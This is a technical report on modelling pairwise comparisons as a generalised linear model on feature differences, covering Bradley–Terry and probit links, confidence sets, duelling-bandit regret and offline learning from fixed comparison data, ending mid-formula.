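# Pairwise comparisons as a generalised linear model on differences, and when known regret bounds apply

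## Comparisons, utilities and the step to differences

A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two options is better. For example, a taster prefers one of two wines, one chess player beats another, or a search-engine user clicks on results from one ranking rather than another. Statisticians have modelled such data for about a century, usually by assuming that each option has a hidden numerical score, its utility, and that the option with the higher utility wins more often, though not always. The best-known model of this kind is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses, which range from sport and psychometrics to the training of language models. In language-model training, people compare two responses to the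 same prompt, and a reward model learns a score from their choices.

Comparisons are useful because absolute scores are often hard to get. Few people can rate the taste of a dish on a stable numerical scale, but most can say which of two dishes they like better. However, each answer is a single noisy bit and gives information only about the gap between two utilities. That gap can serve as the input of a generalised linear model (GLM), a standard statistical model with a large theory of estimation. This report examines how much of that theory, and of the theory of sequential decision-making built on it, holds for comparisons.

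### Utilities and links

Each option has a known feature vector x, a list of d numbers that describe it. In the linear case its utility is u(x) = xᵀθ*, a weighted sum of the features. The weights θ* are unknown in advance but the same for all options. Large sets of options are therefore manageable, because a learner who has estimated the d weights can score an option that no one has compared with anything.

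To get from utilities to answers, suppose that the judge (a person, or a system that issues preferences) perceives each utility with some error. In the account that Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, give, the judge adds a random error to each of the two utilities, with the errors independent and from the same distribution, and picks the option with the higher total. Option x then wins when the error on y minus the error on x falls below u(x) − u(y). The probability of that event depends on the utility difference alone:

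P(x beats y) = μ(u(x) − u(y)).

The increasing function μ is the link function. (Statisticians usually reserve the word "link" for the inverse of μ. Most of the papers on sequential learning use it for μ itself, and the same usage holds below.)

The distribution of the errors determines the link. If the errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and μ(v) = σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. If the errors are standard Gaussian, their difference is Gaussian with variance 2, so μ(v) = Φ(v/√2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller or probit model, which originated in L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. Both links are S-shaped curves that pass through ½ at zero and flatten towards 0 and 1.

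Three options with two features each serve as a running example: A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, −1), with true weights θ* = (0.8, 0.6). Their utilities are 0.80, 0.96 and −0.60, so B is the best option, A is close behind, and C is far worse.

| First, second | Difference of features | Difference of utilities | First wins (Bradley–Terry) | First wins (probit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
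| B, A | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
| A, C | (1, 1) | 1.40 | 0.802 | 0.839 |
| B, C | (0.6, 1.8) | 1.56 | 0.826 | 0.865 |

The probabilities in the probit column are slightly further from one half because standard Gaussian errors spread less than standard Gumbel errors. The pair in the first row is the hardest to rank because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the inferior A would win about 46 of every hundred comparisons with B.

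The last row follows from the other two, since 0.16 + 1.40 = 1.56. Because differences add in this way, the model needs fewer parameters. A table of win probabilities for n options has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, as Fang and colleagues point out, while a Bradley–Terry model without features has n − 1 free parameters. The same property limits which judgements the model can represent, so no set of utilities can reproduce a cycle like rock–paper–scissors.

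### The difference identity

Write o = 1 if the judge prefers x to y and o = 0 otherwise. The expected value of o is the probability that x wins, and because the utility is linear, the two feature vectors merge into one:

μ(u(x) − u(y)) = μ(xᵀθ* − yᵀθ*) = μ((x − y)ᵀθ*).

Let z = x − y be the difference vector, and let ε be whatever is left of the answer after subtracting its expected value. Then

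o = μ(zᵀθ*) + ε.

A GLM is a model in which the expected observation is a fixed function of a linear score. This equation has that form, with z in place of a single option's features. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, state the connection for the logistic link. *DP-Dueling* (2024) later uses it to learn from preferences under a privacy constraint, and *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) starts from the same formula with a general link.

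The middle step relies on linearity. If the utility is a nonlinear function f of the features, the answer still depends on f(x) − f(y), but this difference generally can't be recovered from x − y. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) treats this wider case by working with the whole class of functions of the form f(x) − f(y).

For any given pair, the noise ε takes one of two values, which are always one unit apart. The first option wins with probability p = μ(zᵀθ*), in which case ε = 1 − p, and loses with probability 1 − p, in which case ε = −p. The mean is therefore p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. When a judge compares A with C, for instance, ε is 0.198 about 80% of the time and −0.802 otherwise. The variance, p(1 − p), changes from pair to pair and is largest for evenly matched options.

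Estimation theorems for GLMs need some control on how often the noise is large. The usual condition is that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, which Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, write as

E[e^(λε) | past] ≤ e^(λ²s²/2) for every real λ.

Roughly, the tails of ε are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s. Comparison noise satisfies the condition with s = ½ for every pair and every link. Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of E[e^(λε)]. Then ψ(0) = 0, and ψ′(0) = 0 because ε has mean zero. The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance of a variable that takes two values one unit apart, so it equals q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1 and is at most ¼. Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²/8, which is λ²s²/2 with s = ½.

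The condition matters in practice. After n independent comparisons of one pair, the chance that the first option's observed win rate exceeds its true win probability by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). For a thousand comparisons and t = 0.05, this bound is below 0.7%.

The words "given the past" in the condition let the learner use earlier answers to choose each pair, but the answer itself may depend only on the two options and fresh chance. Fang and colleagues note that in real data, which objects are compared can depend on how good they are, which the standard independence assumption leaves out. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) deals with a more serious failure, in which an adversary tampers with some of the answers before the learner sees them. In those rounds, the mean of ε is no longer zero and the identity fails.

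### Why the link is symmetric

Swapping the two options replaces z by −z. If exactly one of them wins, and if the order of presentation has no effect, then P(x beats y) and P(y beats x) add up to one:

μ(v) + μ(−v) = 1.

In particular, μ(0) = ½. Both links above satisfy the condition. So does any link that comes from two independent errors with the same continuous distribution, because the difference of the errors is symmetric around zero. In papers that allow a general link, the condition is an explicit assumption.

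A judge who favours whichever option comes first would violate it. So would home advantage in sport, which can be modelled by adding a feature with value 1 for the home side and 0 for the visitors. The difference vector then has a coordinate that records which side is at home, and the bias is one more weight to estimate. Ties require a model with three possible outcomes instead of two.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

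Adding 5 to the utilities of A, B and C leaves every difference, and therefore every win probability, unchanged, so no number of comparisons could detect the change. In Bradley and Terry's original form, each option has a positive score w, and x wins with probability w(x)/(w(x) + w(y)). Equivalently, multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing, as Wu and Junker (2022) note in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. Statisticians remove the ambiguity by convention, for example by making the utilities sum to zero or by fixing one option's utility at zero. The convention affects the reported value and standard error of a single utility, but not the difference between two utilities.

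When options have features, comparisons don't determine the utility that comes from features the two options share. If A, B and C each have a third feature equal to 1, the third coordinate of every difference vector is 1 − 1 = 0, so that feature's weight has no effect. Features of the prompt cancel in the same way when a judge compares two responses to one prompt. A reward model can therefore learn which response is better without learning how the value of a good answer to one prompt compares with that of a good answer to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that, for reward models, comparing learned utilities is meaningful only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. If judges compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data may not determine how a poem's score relates to a program's.

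Even when the options differ, the choice of pairs limits what a learner can infer. Suppose a judge compares only A and C. The difference vector is (1, 1), so the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights, 1.40. The weights (1, 0.4) have the same sum and therefore predict the same win probability, 0.802. But they give A utility 1 and B utility 0.92, which reverses the ranking of the top two options. No number of comparisons between A and C can settle which ranking is right, so the learner has to test another direction. Keeping track of which directions it has tested is central to every method that follows.

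The model without features is the special case in which each of the N options is represented by a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The difference between two such vectors has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, so it is perpendicular to the all-ones vector. Comparisons therefore can't detect a constant added to every score. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) therefore works only with score vectors that sum to zero.

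Comparing an option with itself gives no information about θ*, because z = 0 and each copy wins with probability ½ for every possible θ*.

Comparisons do reveal the scale of the utilities. Doubling θ* would raise A's chance of beating C from 0.802 to 0.943. The link sets the unit of measurement, which is the size of the judge's errors, so a learner who didn't know the link would not know that unit.

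### Two sequential problems

So far the pairs could have come from any source. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses what to try in each of T rounds, and poor choices reduce its reward while it learns. *Parametric Bandits*, by Filippi, Cappé and colleagues (2010), introduced the GLM bandit, which uses a GLM to model the reward. In each round the learner picks one vector x and receives a reward with mean μ(xᵀθ*). Its regret is the expected reward of the best available vector minus that of the vector it picked, summed over the rounds.

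The duelling bandit replaces the reward with a comparison. Yue and colleagues proposed it in 2009 for a fixed set of K options. In each round, the learner picks two options, possibly the same one twice, and sees only which won. Later versions, such as the one in Saha's *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021), add features and let the available options change from round to round.

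With two options in play there is more than one sensible way to count the loss. Let u_max be the utility of the best option available in the round. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give the two standard definitions for a duel between x and y:

average regret: u_max − (u(x) + u(y))/2

weak regret: u_max − max(u(x), u(y)).

Each sums over the T rounds. Average regret fits a case where someone has to live with both options, such as a search engine that mixes the results of two rankings on one page. Weak regret fits a case where the user takes the better of the two and ignores the other. To bring average regret to zero the learner must play the best option against itself; for weak regret it is enough that the best option takes part. In the example:

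| Pair played | Average regret | Weak regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, B | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.08 | 0 |
| A, A | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B, C | 0.78 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.86 | 0.16 |

Weak regret can never exceed average regret, so an upper bound on average regret covers both.

Yue and colleagues originally measured loss by how far the best option's probability of beating each of the two chosen options exceeds ½. For utilities between 0 and 1 and the logistic link, Saha and Gopalan show that the average of those two excesses, summed over rounds, lies between 1/(4e) and ½ of the average regret in utilities. The two measures therefore differ by at most a constant factor when utilities are bounded. When utility gaps are very large, regret in utilities can be much larger than regret in win probabilities, because a win probability can't exceed 1 however bad the losing option is. If only the learner's final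 choice matters, the analogous quantity is that choice's suboptimality, the utility lost relative to the best option.

The table also shows the basic difficulty of duelling. Only B against B has zero average regret, but a duel of B with itself carries no information. A learner that settles too early on A against A loses 0.16 in every round and gets no evidence of its mistake. An ordinary bandit learner doesn't face this problem in the same form, because each pull gives it some information about the arm pulled.

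### What might carry over

The identity makes each duel look like a round of a GLM bandit with z as the chosen vector. Saha and Gopalan use this connection only to estimate θ*, because their regret is not the GLM bandit's regret. The "reward" in a duel is a win for the first option, which is most likely when a strong option meets a weak one. Saha warns that a GLM bandit algorithm run on pairs would favour such duels.

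It helps to distinguish estimation theorems, algorithms and regret bounds. An estimation theorem bounds the error in weights estimated from vectors and noisy responses. It requires the identity, the noise condition and enough variety in the difference vectors, but no definition of regret. An algorithm uses past answers to make the next choice, and a rule for choosing one vector doesn't automatically make sense for choosing two options. A regret bound limits the total loss of a particular algorithm under a particular definition of loss, and it can fail even when the estimates are as accurate as before. The cases below cover whether each of the three still applies when x is replaced by x − y.

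## Estimating utilities from differences: which GLM results apply

The error bound for the estimated weights needs the fewest changes to apply to pairwise comparisons. Filippi and colleagues and Li and colleagues proved versions of it for GLM bandits, and Saha and Gopalan restated it for duels. The proof doesn't require each vector to describe a single option, so it also works for difference vectors.

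### From the likelihood equation to an ellipsoid

After t comparisons the learner has difference vectors z₁, …, z_t and answers o₁, …, o_t. Under the Bradley–Terry model, setting the gradient of the log-likelihood to zero gives an equation for the estimate θ̂:

Σ (o_s − μ(z_sᵀθ̂)) z_s = 0.

The solution matches predicted wins to observed wins along every feature. For links such as the probit, this condition is not exactly the maximum-likelihood equation, and Filippi and colleagues call the resulting estimator the maximum quasi-likelihood estimator. The bound below still holds for it, because the argument relies only on the model giving the correct mean for each answer.

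Substituting o_s = μ(z_sᵀθ*) + ε_s and rearranging puts the estimation error on one side and the noise on the other:

Σ (μ(z_sᵀθ̂) − μ(z_sᵀθ*)) z_s = N, where N = Σ ε_s z_s.

Let Δ = θ̂ − θ*. By the mean-value theorem, each bracket equals m_s z_sᵀΔ, where m_s is the slope of μ at some point between z_sᵀθ* and z_sᵀθ̂. Taking the inner product of both sides with Δ gives

Σ m_s (z_sᵀΔ)² = ΔᵀN.

This is where the slope constant κ enters. (Some of the papers use κ for the smallest slope itself; here it is always the inverse of that slope.) Every m_s is at least 1/κ, so the left side is at least ΔᵀVΔ/κ, where V is the design matrix Σ z_s z_sᵀ. Write ‖a‖_M for √(aᵀMa). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most ‖Δ‖_V ‖N‖_{V⁻¹}. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_V leaves

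‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ κ ‖N‖_{V⁻¹}.

The step requires θ̂ to lie in the region over which κ was computed. A simple way to ensure this is to maximise the likelihood only over weight vectors of length at most S, where S is a known bound on the length of θ*. If the maximum falls on the boundary, the equation for ΔᵀN becomes an inequality in the direction the proof requires, so the conclusion still holds.

It remains to bound the noise. Fix any vector a and consider exp(aᵀN − s²aᵀVa/2), where s is the sub-Gaussian parameter. Each new comparison multiplies this quantity by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. The same holds after averaging over vectors a from a Gaussian distribution, and that average has a closed form. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that such a quantity, which starts at 1, ever exceeds 1/δ to at most δ. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 −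 δ and for all t at once,

‖N‖² in the norm of (V + I)⁻¹ ≤ 2s² log(√det(V + I)/δ).

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published this self-normalised bound in 2011. It holds even when the learner uses earlier answers to choose each pair.

Suppose that feature vectors have length at most 1. Difference vectors then have length at most 2, and det(V + I) is at most (1 + 4t/d)^d. Suppose also that the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least 1. Replacing (V + I)⁻¹ by V⁻¹ then at most doubles the squared norm. With s = ½ for comparisons, the result is

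‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ β, where β = κ √((d/2) log(1 + 4t/d) + log(1/δ)).

The true weights therefore lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in the directions the comparisons have tested often and wide in the others. Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds the error of the estimated utility difference along any z by the confidence width, β‖z‖_{V⁻¹}.

The published constants are smaller. For s = ½, the lemma of Li and colleagues has half this radius and uses 2t/d in place of 4t/d. Saha and Gopalan keep both of these constants for differences, although their difference vectors can have length 2. The standard inequality puts 2s² rather than s² in front of log(1/δ), so it doesn't seem to support the smaller constants. The regret bounds grow at the same rate either way, but an interval with the smaller constants might miss the true value more often than intended.

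Even the published constants give wide intervals. If the learner in the running example has compared A with C 500 times and B with A 500 times, with S = 1 and δ = 0.05, then κ = 9.5 and β is about 31. The width for B against A is 31/√500, or about 1.4, while the actual difference is 0.16. Getting the width below 0.16 would take about 54,000 comparisons of each pair, whereas a textbook large-sample interval for that one pair would need about 600. Filippi and colleagues also found that their algorithm performed poorly at moderate sample sizes with the theoretical width. In their experiments they used a much smaller width, which has an asymptotic justification but no finite-sample proof.

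### What each condition becomes for pairs

**Known link.** The learner must know μ as a function of the utility difference. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model but presses a random button 20% of the time. A then beats C with probability 0.742 instead of 0.802, and a learner who assumes the logistic link estimates a difference of 1.06 instead of 1.40. The estimates are also inconsistent. The differences for B against A (0.13) and A against C (1.06) sum to 1.19, but comparing B with C directly gives 1.16. More data narrows the confidence ellipsoid around the wrong weights. A later section covers algorithms that don't need a known link.

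If ‖x‖ ≤ 1 for every option, then each difference z = x − y has length at most 2. Since zᵀθ* = (z/2)ᵀ(2θ*), a theorem for vectors of length at most 1 and weights of length at most S applies to differences with 2S in place of S. A raw word count violates the condition on ‖x‖, because a 50-word answer and a 5,000-word answer differ by 4,950 in that coordinate. Rescaling the feature or taking its logarithm restores a usable bound.

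**Positive minimum slope.** The logistic curve is never flat, but its slope approaches zero as the difference grows, so κ is finite only over a bounded range. If a judge always picks the better option, the link is a step function with slope zero everywhere except at the jump, and the bound becomes infinite. These answers are highly informative, but proving a regret bound for them requires a different argument. Noisy judges can cause a related problem when their answers all favour one option. A wins its first ten comparisons with C about 11% of the time, and the likelihood then keeps rising as the estimated difference goes to infinity. Restricting the estimate to length at most S prevents this.

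The noise must have mean zero given the history, which means that earlier answers must not change the win probability for a given pair. Pairs taken from a single ranking violate this condition. Suppose a judge ranks B above A above C, which gives three comparisons. Given that B beat A and A beat C, B is certain to beat C, so the noise in that third comparison has mean 0.174 instead of zero. Ten ranked options yield 45 pairs, which would have 2⁴⁵ possible outcomes if the answers were independent, but there are fewer than 2²² possible rankings. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the ellipsoid too small. If the judge's errors are independent across options, pairs with no option in common are independent, so one ranking of ten options supplies five usable comparisons.

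Filtering the answers distorts the estimate more. Suppose a company asks two judges about every pair and keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If each judge independently prefers x with probability p, the odds in favour of x among the kept pairs are (p/(1 − p))². Under the logistic link, squaring the odds doubles the utility difference, so the estimate converges to 2θ*.

The design matrix must cover the span of the options' vectors when the learner observes single options, but only the span of their differences, which can be smaller, when it observes comparisons. In the earlier example with a constant third feature, the vectors of A, B and C span three dimensions and their differences span two. The missing direction can't affect a choice among these options, so the learner can work in the smaller space. An untested direction within that space does matter, as in the earlier case where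 a judge compared only A and C.

All answers must come from the same fixed weights θ\*. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer B to A by 4. On average, B is better by 0.4. But A wins 54% of comparisons because the logistic curve compresses strong preferences, so the fitted utilities rank A first. If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can estimate separate weights for each group, which takes more parameters and more data.

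### The price of a doubled range

The slope constant worsens most when we move from options to differences. For the logistic link, 1/σ′(v) = 2 + e^v + e^(−v), which grows exponentially with |v|. If utilities lie in [−U, U], |v| can be as large as U for a single option and 2U for a difference.

| Range of utilities | κ for single options | κ for differences | Extra data for the same width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
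| [−1, 1] | 5.1 | 9.5 | 3.5 times |
| [−3, 3] | 22 | 405 | about 340 times |
| [−5, 5] | 150 | 22,000 | about 21,000 times |

The last column squares the ratio of the two constants because the width is proportional to κ and inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The column compares the guarantees for equal average design matrices and leaves out logarithms. It doesn't measure how many more comparisons a learner would need in practice.

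The doubling depends on the range being centred at zero. If utilities lie in [0, 5], their differences lie in [−5, 5], and κ is 150 for both ranges. For comparisons, κ depends only on the gap between the utilities of the best and worst options.

A learner who can choose pairs can also avoid the flat part of the curve. With S = 5, a difference vector of length 2 allows utility differences up to 10, while one of length 0.4 allows differences up to 2 and brings κ back to 9.5. Short vectors add less to V: up to 0.16 each along their own direction, compared with 4 for the longest ones. But the data needed for a given width grows with κ², so under this bound the shorter vectors still need far less data. A learner with a fixed dataset doesn't have that choice. Later work on regret removes κ from the leading term.

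### Random exploration and context diversity

The proof above assumed that the smallest eigenvalue of V was at least 1. Li and colleagues ensure this by having the learner choose options at random in the opening rounds. This works only if the chosen vectors eventually span every direction, so the paper assumes that the sets of options are drawn independently from one distribution and that the average of xxᵀ over the options has all its eigenvalues above some σ₀² > 0. Later papers call this assumption context diversity. The number of random rounds sufficient to guarantee the bound on V grows roughly like d divided by the square of the smallest eigenvalue of that average.

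For duels, Saha and Gopalan replace xxᵀ with (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ. When x and y are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average of this matrix is twice the covariance matrix of the features, so the features' mean drops out. This makes the condition stricter. A constant feature can help satisfy the assumption for single options, but it adds nothing to the covariance. Prompt features don't help either, however much the prompts vary, because they cancel between two answers to the same prompt. A dataset can therefore be diverse enough for ratings but have no diversity in some directions for comparisons.

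The ellipsoid doesn't actually need the random rounds. Filippi and colleagues start by playing d options whose vectors form a basis, and a duelling learner can do the same with d pairs whose differences form one. Adding a multiple of the identity to V also works. If the learner restricts θ̂ to length S, the same argument gives, for any λ > 0,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{V+λI} ≤ κ ‖N‖_{(V+λI)⁻¹} + 2S√λ,

with no assumption about where the options come from.

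Li and colleagues prove a sharper bound that requires diverse comparisons. For any fixed direction z, the error is at most (3κ/2)√log(1/δ) ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} when s = ½. The multiplier no longer depends on the dimension, which lowers the regret from order d√T to order √(dT) when each round offers only a few options. The answers must be independent given the pairs, and the comparisons must test every direction very heavily. Saha and Gopalan's version for duels requires the smallest eigenvalue of V to be at least 8κ⁴(d² + log(3/δ)). With κ = 9.5, d = 2 and δ = 0.05, that takes more than 260,000 comparisons, even if all of them use difference vectors of the maximum length.

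The κ⁴ comes from the slopes m_s in the mean-value step. These slopes depend on θ̂ and hence on the noise, so the error along z is a sum of noise terms whose weights depend on the same noise. The usual inequalities for such sums require weights fixed in advance. Li and colleagues therefore evaluate the slopes at θ* and show that the replacement is harmless, which is true only if θ̂ is already accurate in every direction.

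Bae and Lee (2026), in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, avoid this by splitting the data. Their algorithm, SupSplitLog, computes a rough estimate from a pilot set and then improves it with a single Newton step on the remaining samples. The slopes in that step come from the pilot estimate, so the noise in the remaining samples doesn't affect them. The algorithm adds a sample to the pilot set if the pilot data still cover its direction poorly. Its regret is of order κ√(dT) + κ^2.5 d^2.5 up to logarithms, and it needs no random opening phase. In the bound of Li and colleagues, the terms that depend on σ₀ grow at least as fast as d⁵, because σ₀² can't exceed 1/d for vectors of length at most 1.

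The remaining restriction is that past choices and rewards must not influence the options on offer. A chatbot user whose next question depends on the previous answer would violate it. Bae and Lee prove their result for yes-or-no rewards. The estimator also works for differences if the bound on the weights is doubled, since it requires only a known vector and a binary answer with a logistic mean. This does not establish the regret bound for differences, because SupSplitLog selects one option per round. A duelling version would need a rule for selecting pairs that keeps the same separation between the choice of samples and their noise.

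### Likelihood-ratio sets and one-pass estimates

An ellipsoid whose radius contains κ treats every comparison as if it fell on the flattest part of the curve. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, use the likelihood itself instead. Let L(θ) be the negative log-likelihood, and let θ̂ minimise it over weights of length at most S. Their confidence set contains every θ of length at most S for which

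L(θ) − L(θ̂) ≤ r, where r = log(1/δ) + d log(max(e, 2eSℓ/d)),

and ℓ is the largest rate at which L can change per unit of distance in θ.

The proof again starts from a quantity with expected value 1, this time the likelihood ratio exp(L(θ*) − L(θ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, its average over all θ in the ball of radius S never exceeds 1/δ. Shrinking the ball towards θ̂ by a factor c gives a smaller copy with a fraction c^d of the volume, in which L is at most 2Sℓc above its minimum. The average over the full ball is therefore at least c^d exp(L(θ*) − L(θ̂) − 2Sℓc). Combining the two bounds gives L(θ*) − L(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2Sℓc, and a suitable choice of c gives r.

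All of this applies to comparisons. The theorem requires the full distribution of each answer, which the mean determines when the answer is two-valued. Under the logistic link, one comparison contributes (μ(zᵀθ) − o)z to the gradient of L. This contribution has length at most 2, so ℓ is at most 2t. The bound S appears only inside a logarithm, and κ doesn't appear.

Lee and colleagues also derive an ellipsoid, which is easier to use in an algorithm. It requires self-concordance, meaning that |μ″| is at most a constant times μ′, so that the slope can't change too suddenly. The logistic function satisfies this with constant 1. After the doubling, the ellipsoid for differences is

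‖θ − θ̂‖²_H ≤ 2(1 + 2S)(4S²λ + r), where H = λI + Σ μ′(z_sᵀθ̂) z_s z_sᵀ.

The matrix H weights each comparison by the slope at the estimate, so even pairs get full weight and lopsided pairs get less. The theorem covers GLMs in the standard exponential-family form. For two-valued answers with a symmetric link, that form forces the logistic curve, up to scale, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the probit model. The likelihood-ratio set extends to the probit model with a suitable ℓ, because its proof works for any distribution.

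Each maximum likelihood update goes back through all earlier answers, so updates take longer as answers accumulate. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-pass estimator instead. After each answer, the learner approximates the newest loss by a quadratic and minimises that approximation plus a penalty for moving away from the previous estimate. It then discards the answer, keeping only the current weights and one d × d matrix. An update takes on the order of d³ operations, however many rounds have passed. The confidence set is an ellipsoid with no κ in its radius, and under the logistic link it transfers to differences with 2S in place of S.

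The table applies these results to the earlier example, with 500 comparisons of A with C and 500 of B with A. Each entry is the error bound for the utility difference between B and A when δ = 0.05, calculated as if the estimates had converged to the true weights.

| Confidence set | Learner knows ‖θ*‖ ≤ 1 | Learner knows ‖θ*‖ ≤ 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No data, only the bound on θ* | 1.8 | 8.9 |
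| Ellipsoid with κ in the radius | 1.4 | 3,200 |
| One-pass ellipsoid | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Self-concordant ellipsoid | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Likelihood-ratio set (approximate) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the learner has only a loose bound on the weights, the κ-based ellipsoid gives no information, while the likelihood-ratio set barely changes. The one-pass guarantee is weak here because its theorem requires a penalty large enough to outweigh the data from a thousand comparisons. After a million comparisons, split the same way and with S = 1, the one-pass width falls to about 0.14, against 0.04 for the self-concordant ellipsoid. The one-pass estimator is therefore better suited to long runs where computing time is the main constraint. None of these methods could separate B from A after a thousand comparisons.

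### Combining ratings and comparisons

Many systems collect ratings or clicks as well as comparisons. If the same θ* determines both, a learner can add the two log-likelihoods and fit one set of weights, using x for a rating and x − y for a comparison. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a learner who wants to find the best option with as few queries as possible. It extends the likelihood-ratio set of Lee and colleagues to the combined data and derives one ellipsoid from it. Comparisons carry the extra factor of 2 in this ellipsoid because their vectors are longer. The learner then doesn't have to reconcile separate regions for ratings and comparisons, and can choose whichever kind of query is more informative relative to the resources it requires.

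Ratings can also supply what comparisons leave out, such as the weight of a constant feature, but Zeng and colleagues rule out such a feature by assuming that the differences span the whole feature space. Zou, Zeng and Zuo (2026) drop that assumption in *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback*. A recommender receives ratings for the items it shows and occasionally asks the user to compare two topics, such as comedies and horror films. A topic's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of its items. The comparisons may span only part of the feature space, because the ratings and a small multiple of the identity matrix cover the remaining directions. Regret depends only on the items shown, so the comparisons add information without adding regret, and Zou and colleagues prove that they reduce the leading term of the regret bound.

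Pooling ratings and comparisons requires a stronger form of the single-θ* condition, since the same weights must now lie behind both kinds of answer. A reviewer might rate famous brands generously and still choose the cheaper product in a direct comparison. The pooled estimate would then be a compromise that describes neither behaviour, and its confidence set would shrink around it. A learner can test for this by fitting ratings and comparisons separately and building a confidence set for each with error probability δ/2. If the shared model holds, the two sets are disjoint with probability at most δ, so disjoint sets are good evidence against pooling.

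## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

In many applications, all the comparisons are collected before learning starts. A company may have bought 50,000 judgements on pairs of chatbot answers and have no budget for more. It must use them to choose a single option, or a policy, which is a rule that picks one option for each prompt. The loss is the suboptimality of that final choice.

### From estimation error to a near-best choice

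Let û(x) = xᵀθ̂ be the estimated utility, x* the best option and x̂ the option with the highest estimate. Suppose every estimated utility difference is within ε of the true difference. Then

u(x*) − u(x̂) ≤ û(x*) − û(x̂) + ε ≤ ε.

The first step applies the assumption to the pair x*, x̂. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than x̂. This result is the ε-accuracy lemma. If each utility were accurate to within ε instead, the loss could reach 2ε, so bounding the differences directly by ε gives a stronger guarantee.

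The proof uses only one pair, so ε can shrink to the confidence width of that pair:

u(x*) − u(x̂) ≤ β‖x* − x̂‖_{V⁻¹}.

Because x̂ depends on the data, the bound has to hold in every direction at once. The confidence ellipsoid from the previous section gives such a bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

As an example, take d = 2, δ = 0.05 and a link whose slope is at least 0.105, which is the Bradley–Terry model with utility differences of at most 2. Half of the n comparisons have difference vector (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), so V is n/2 times the identity. If x* − x̂ has length 1, the width is β√(2/n). With the radius that Li and colleagues publish, this is

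(0.5/0.105) √(log(1 + n) + log 20) √(2/n),

which falls to 0.1 at n ≈ 64,000. Other ways of computing the radius give very different numbers:

| Calculation | Comparisons for ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Radius β from the previous section | 295,000 |
| Self-normalised bound, using the exact V | 128,000 |
| Published radius of Li and colleagues | 64,000 |
| Large-sample ellipse, every pair at slope 0.105 | 11,400 |
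| Large-sample ellipse, every pair evenly matched | 4,800 |

An ε of 0.1 means that the best option would beat the chosen one at most 52.5% of the time. The first three rows give sample sizes that suffice for this under the worst conditions the assumptions allow, though the third relies on constants questioned in the previous section. They are not estimates of how many comparisons a learner needs. In the running example, by a large-sample calculation, the estimate ranks B above A about 97% of the time after only a thousand comparisons of this kind. The bounds are more useful for showing how the required sample size scales with ε. Halving ε takes slightly more than four times the data.

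### Pessimism and coverage

The bound contains x̂, which the greedy rule picks because it has the highest estimate. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because noise has inflated it, and noise inflates estimates most in directions that the data barely cover. The greedy rule therefore tends to pick options with a large width.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this problem for language-model training. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, a judge compares two responses to each prompt under the Bradley–Terry model, and the learner fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood over weights of bounded length. When V is invertible, their error bound is

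‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ cκ√(d + log(1/δ))

for a universal constant c. It has no log t term, unlike β, because the analysis looks at the data only once and earlier answers did not influence the choice of pairs. The lemma as printed computes κ from the range of a single utility, but its proof uses the range of a difference, which is the right one.

Write x̄(π) for the average feature vector of the options that policy π picks across prompts. The policy's expected utility is x̄(π)ᵀθ*. Zhu and colleagues replace the greedy rule with a pessimistic one. For a fixed reference vector v, the learner maximises

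L(π) = (x̄(π) − v)ᵀθ̂ − w(π), where w(π) = β‖x̄(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹}

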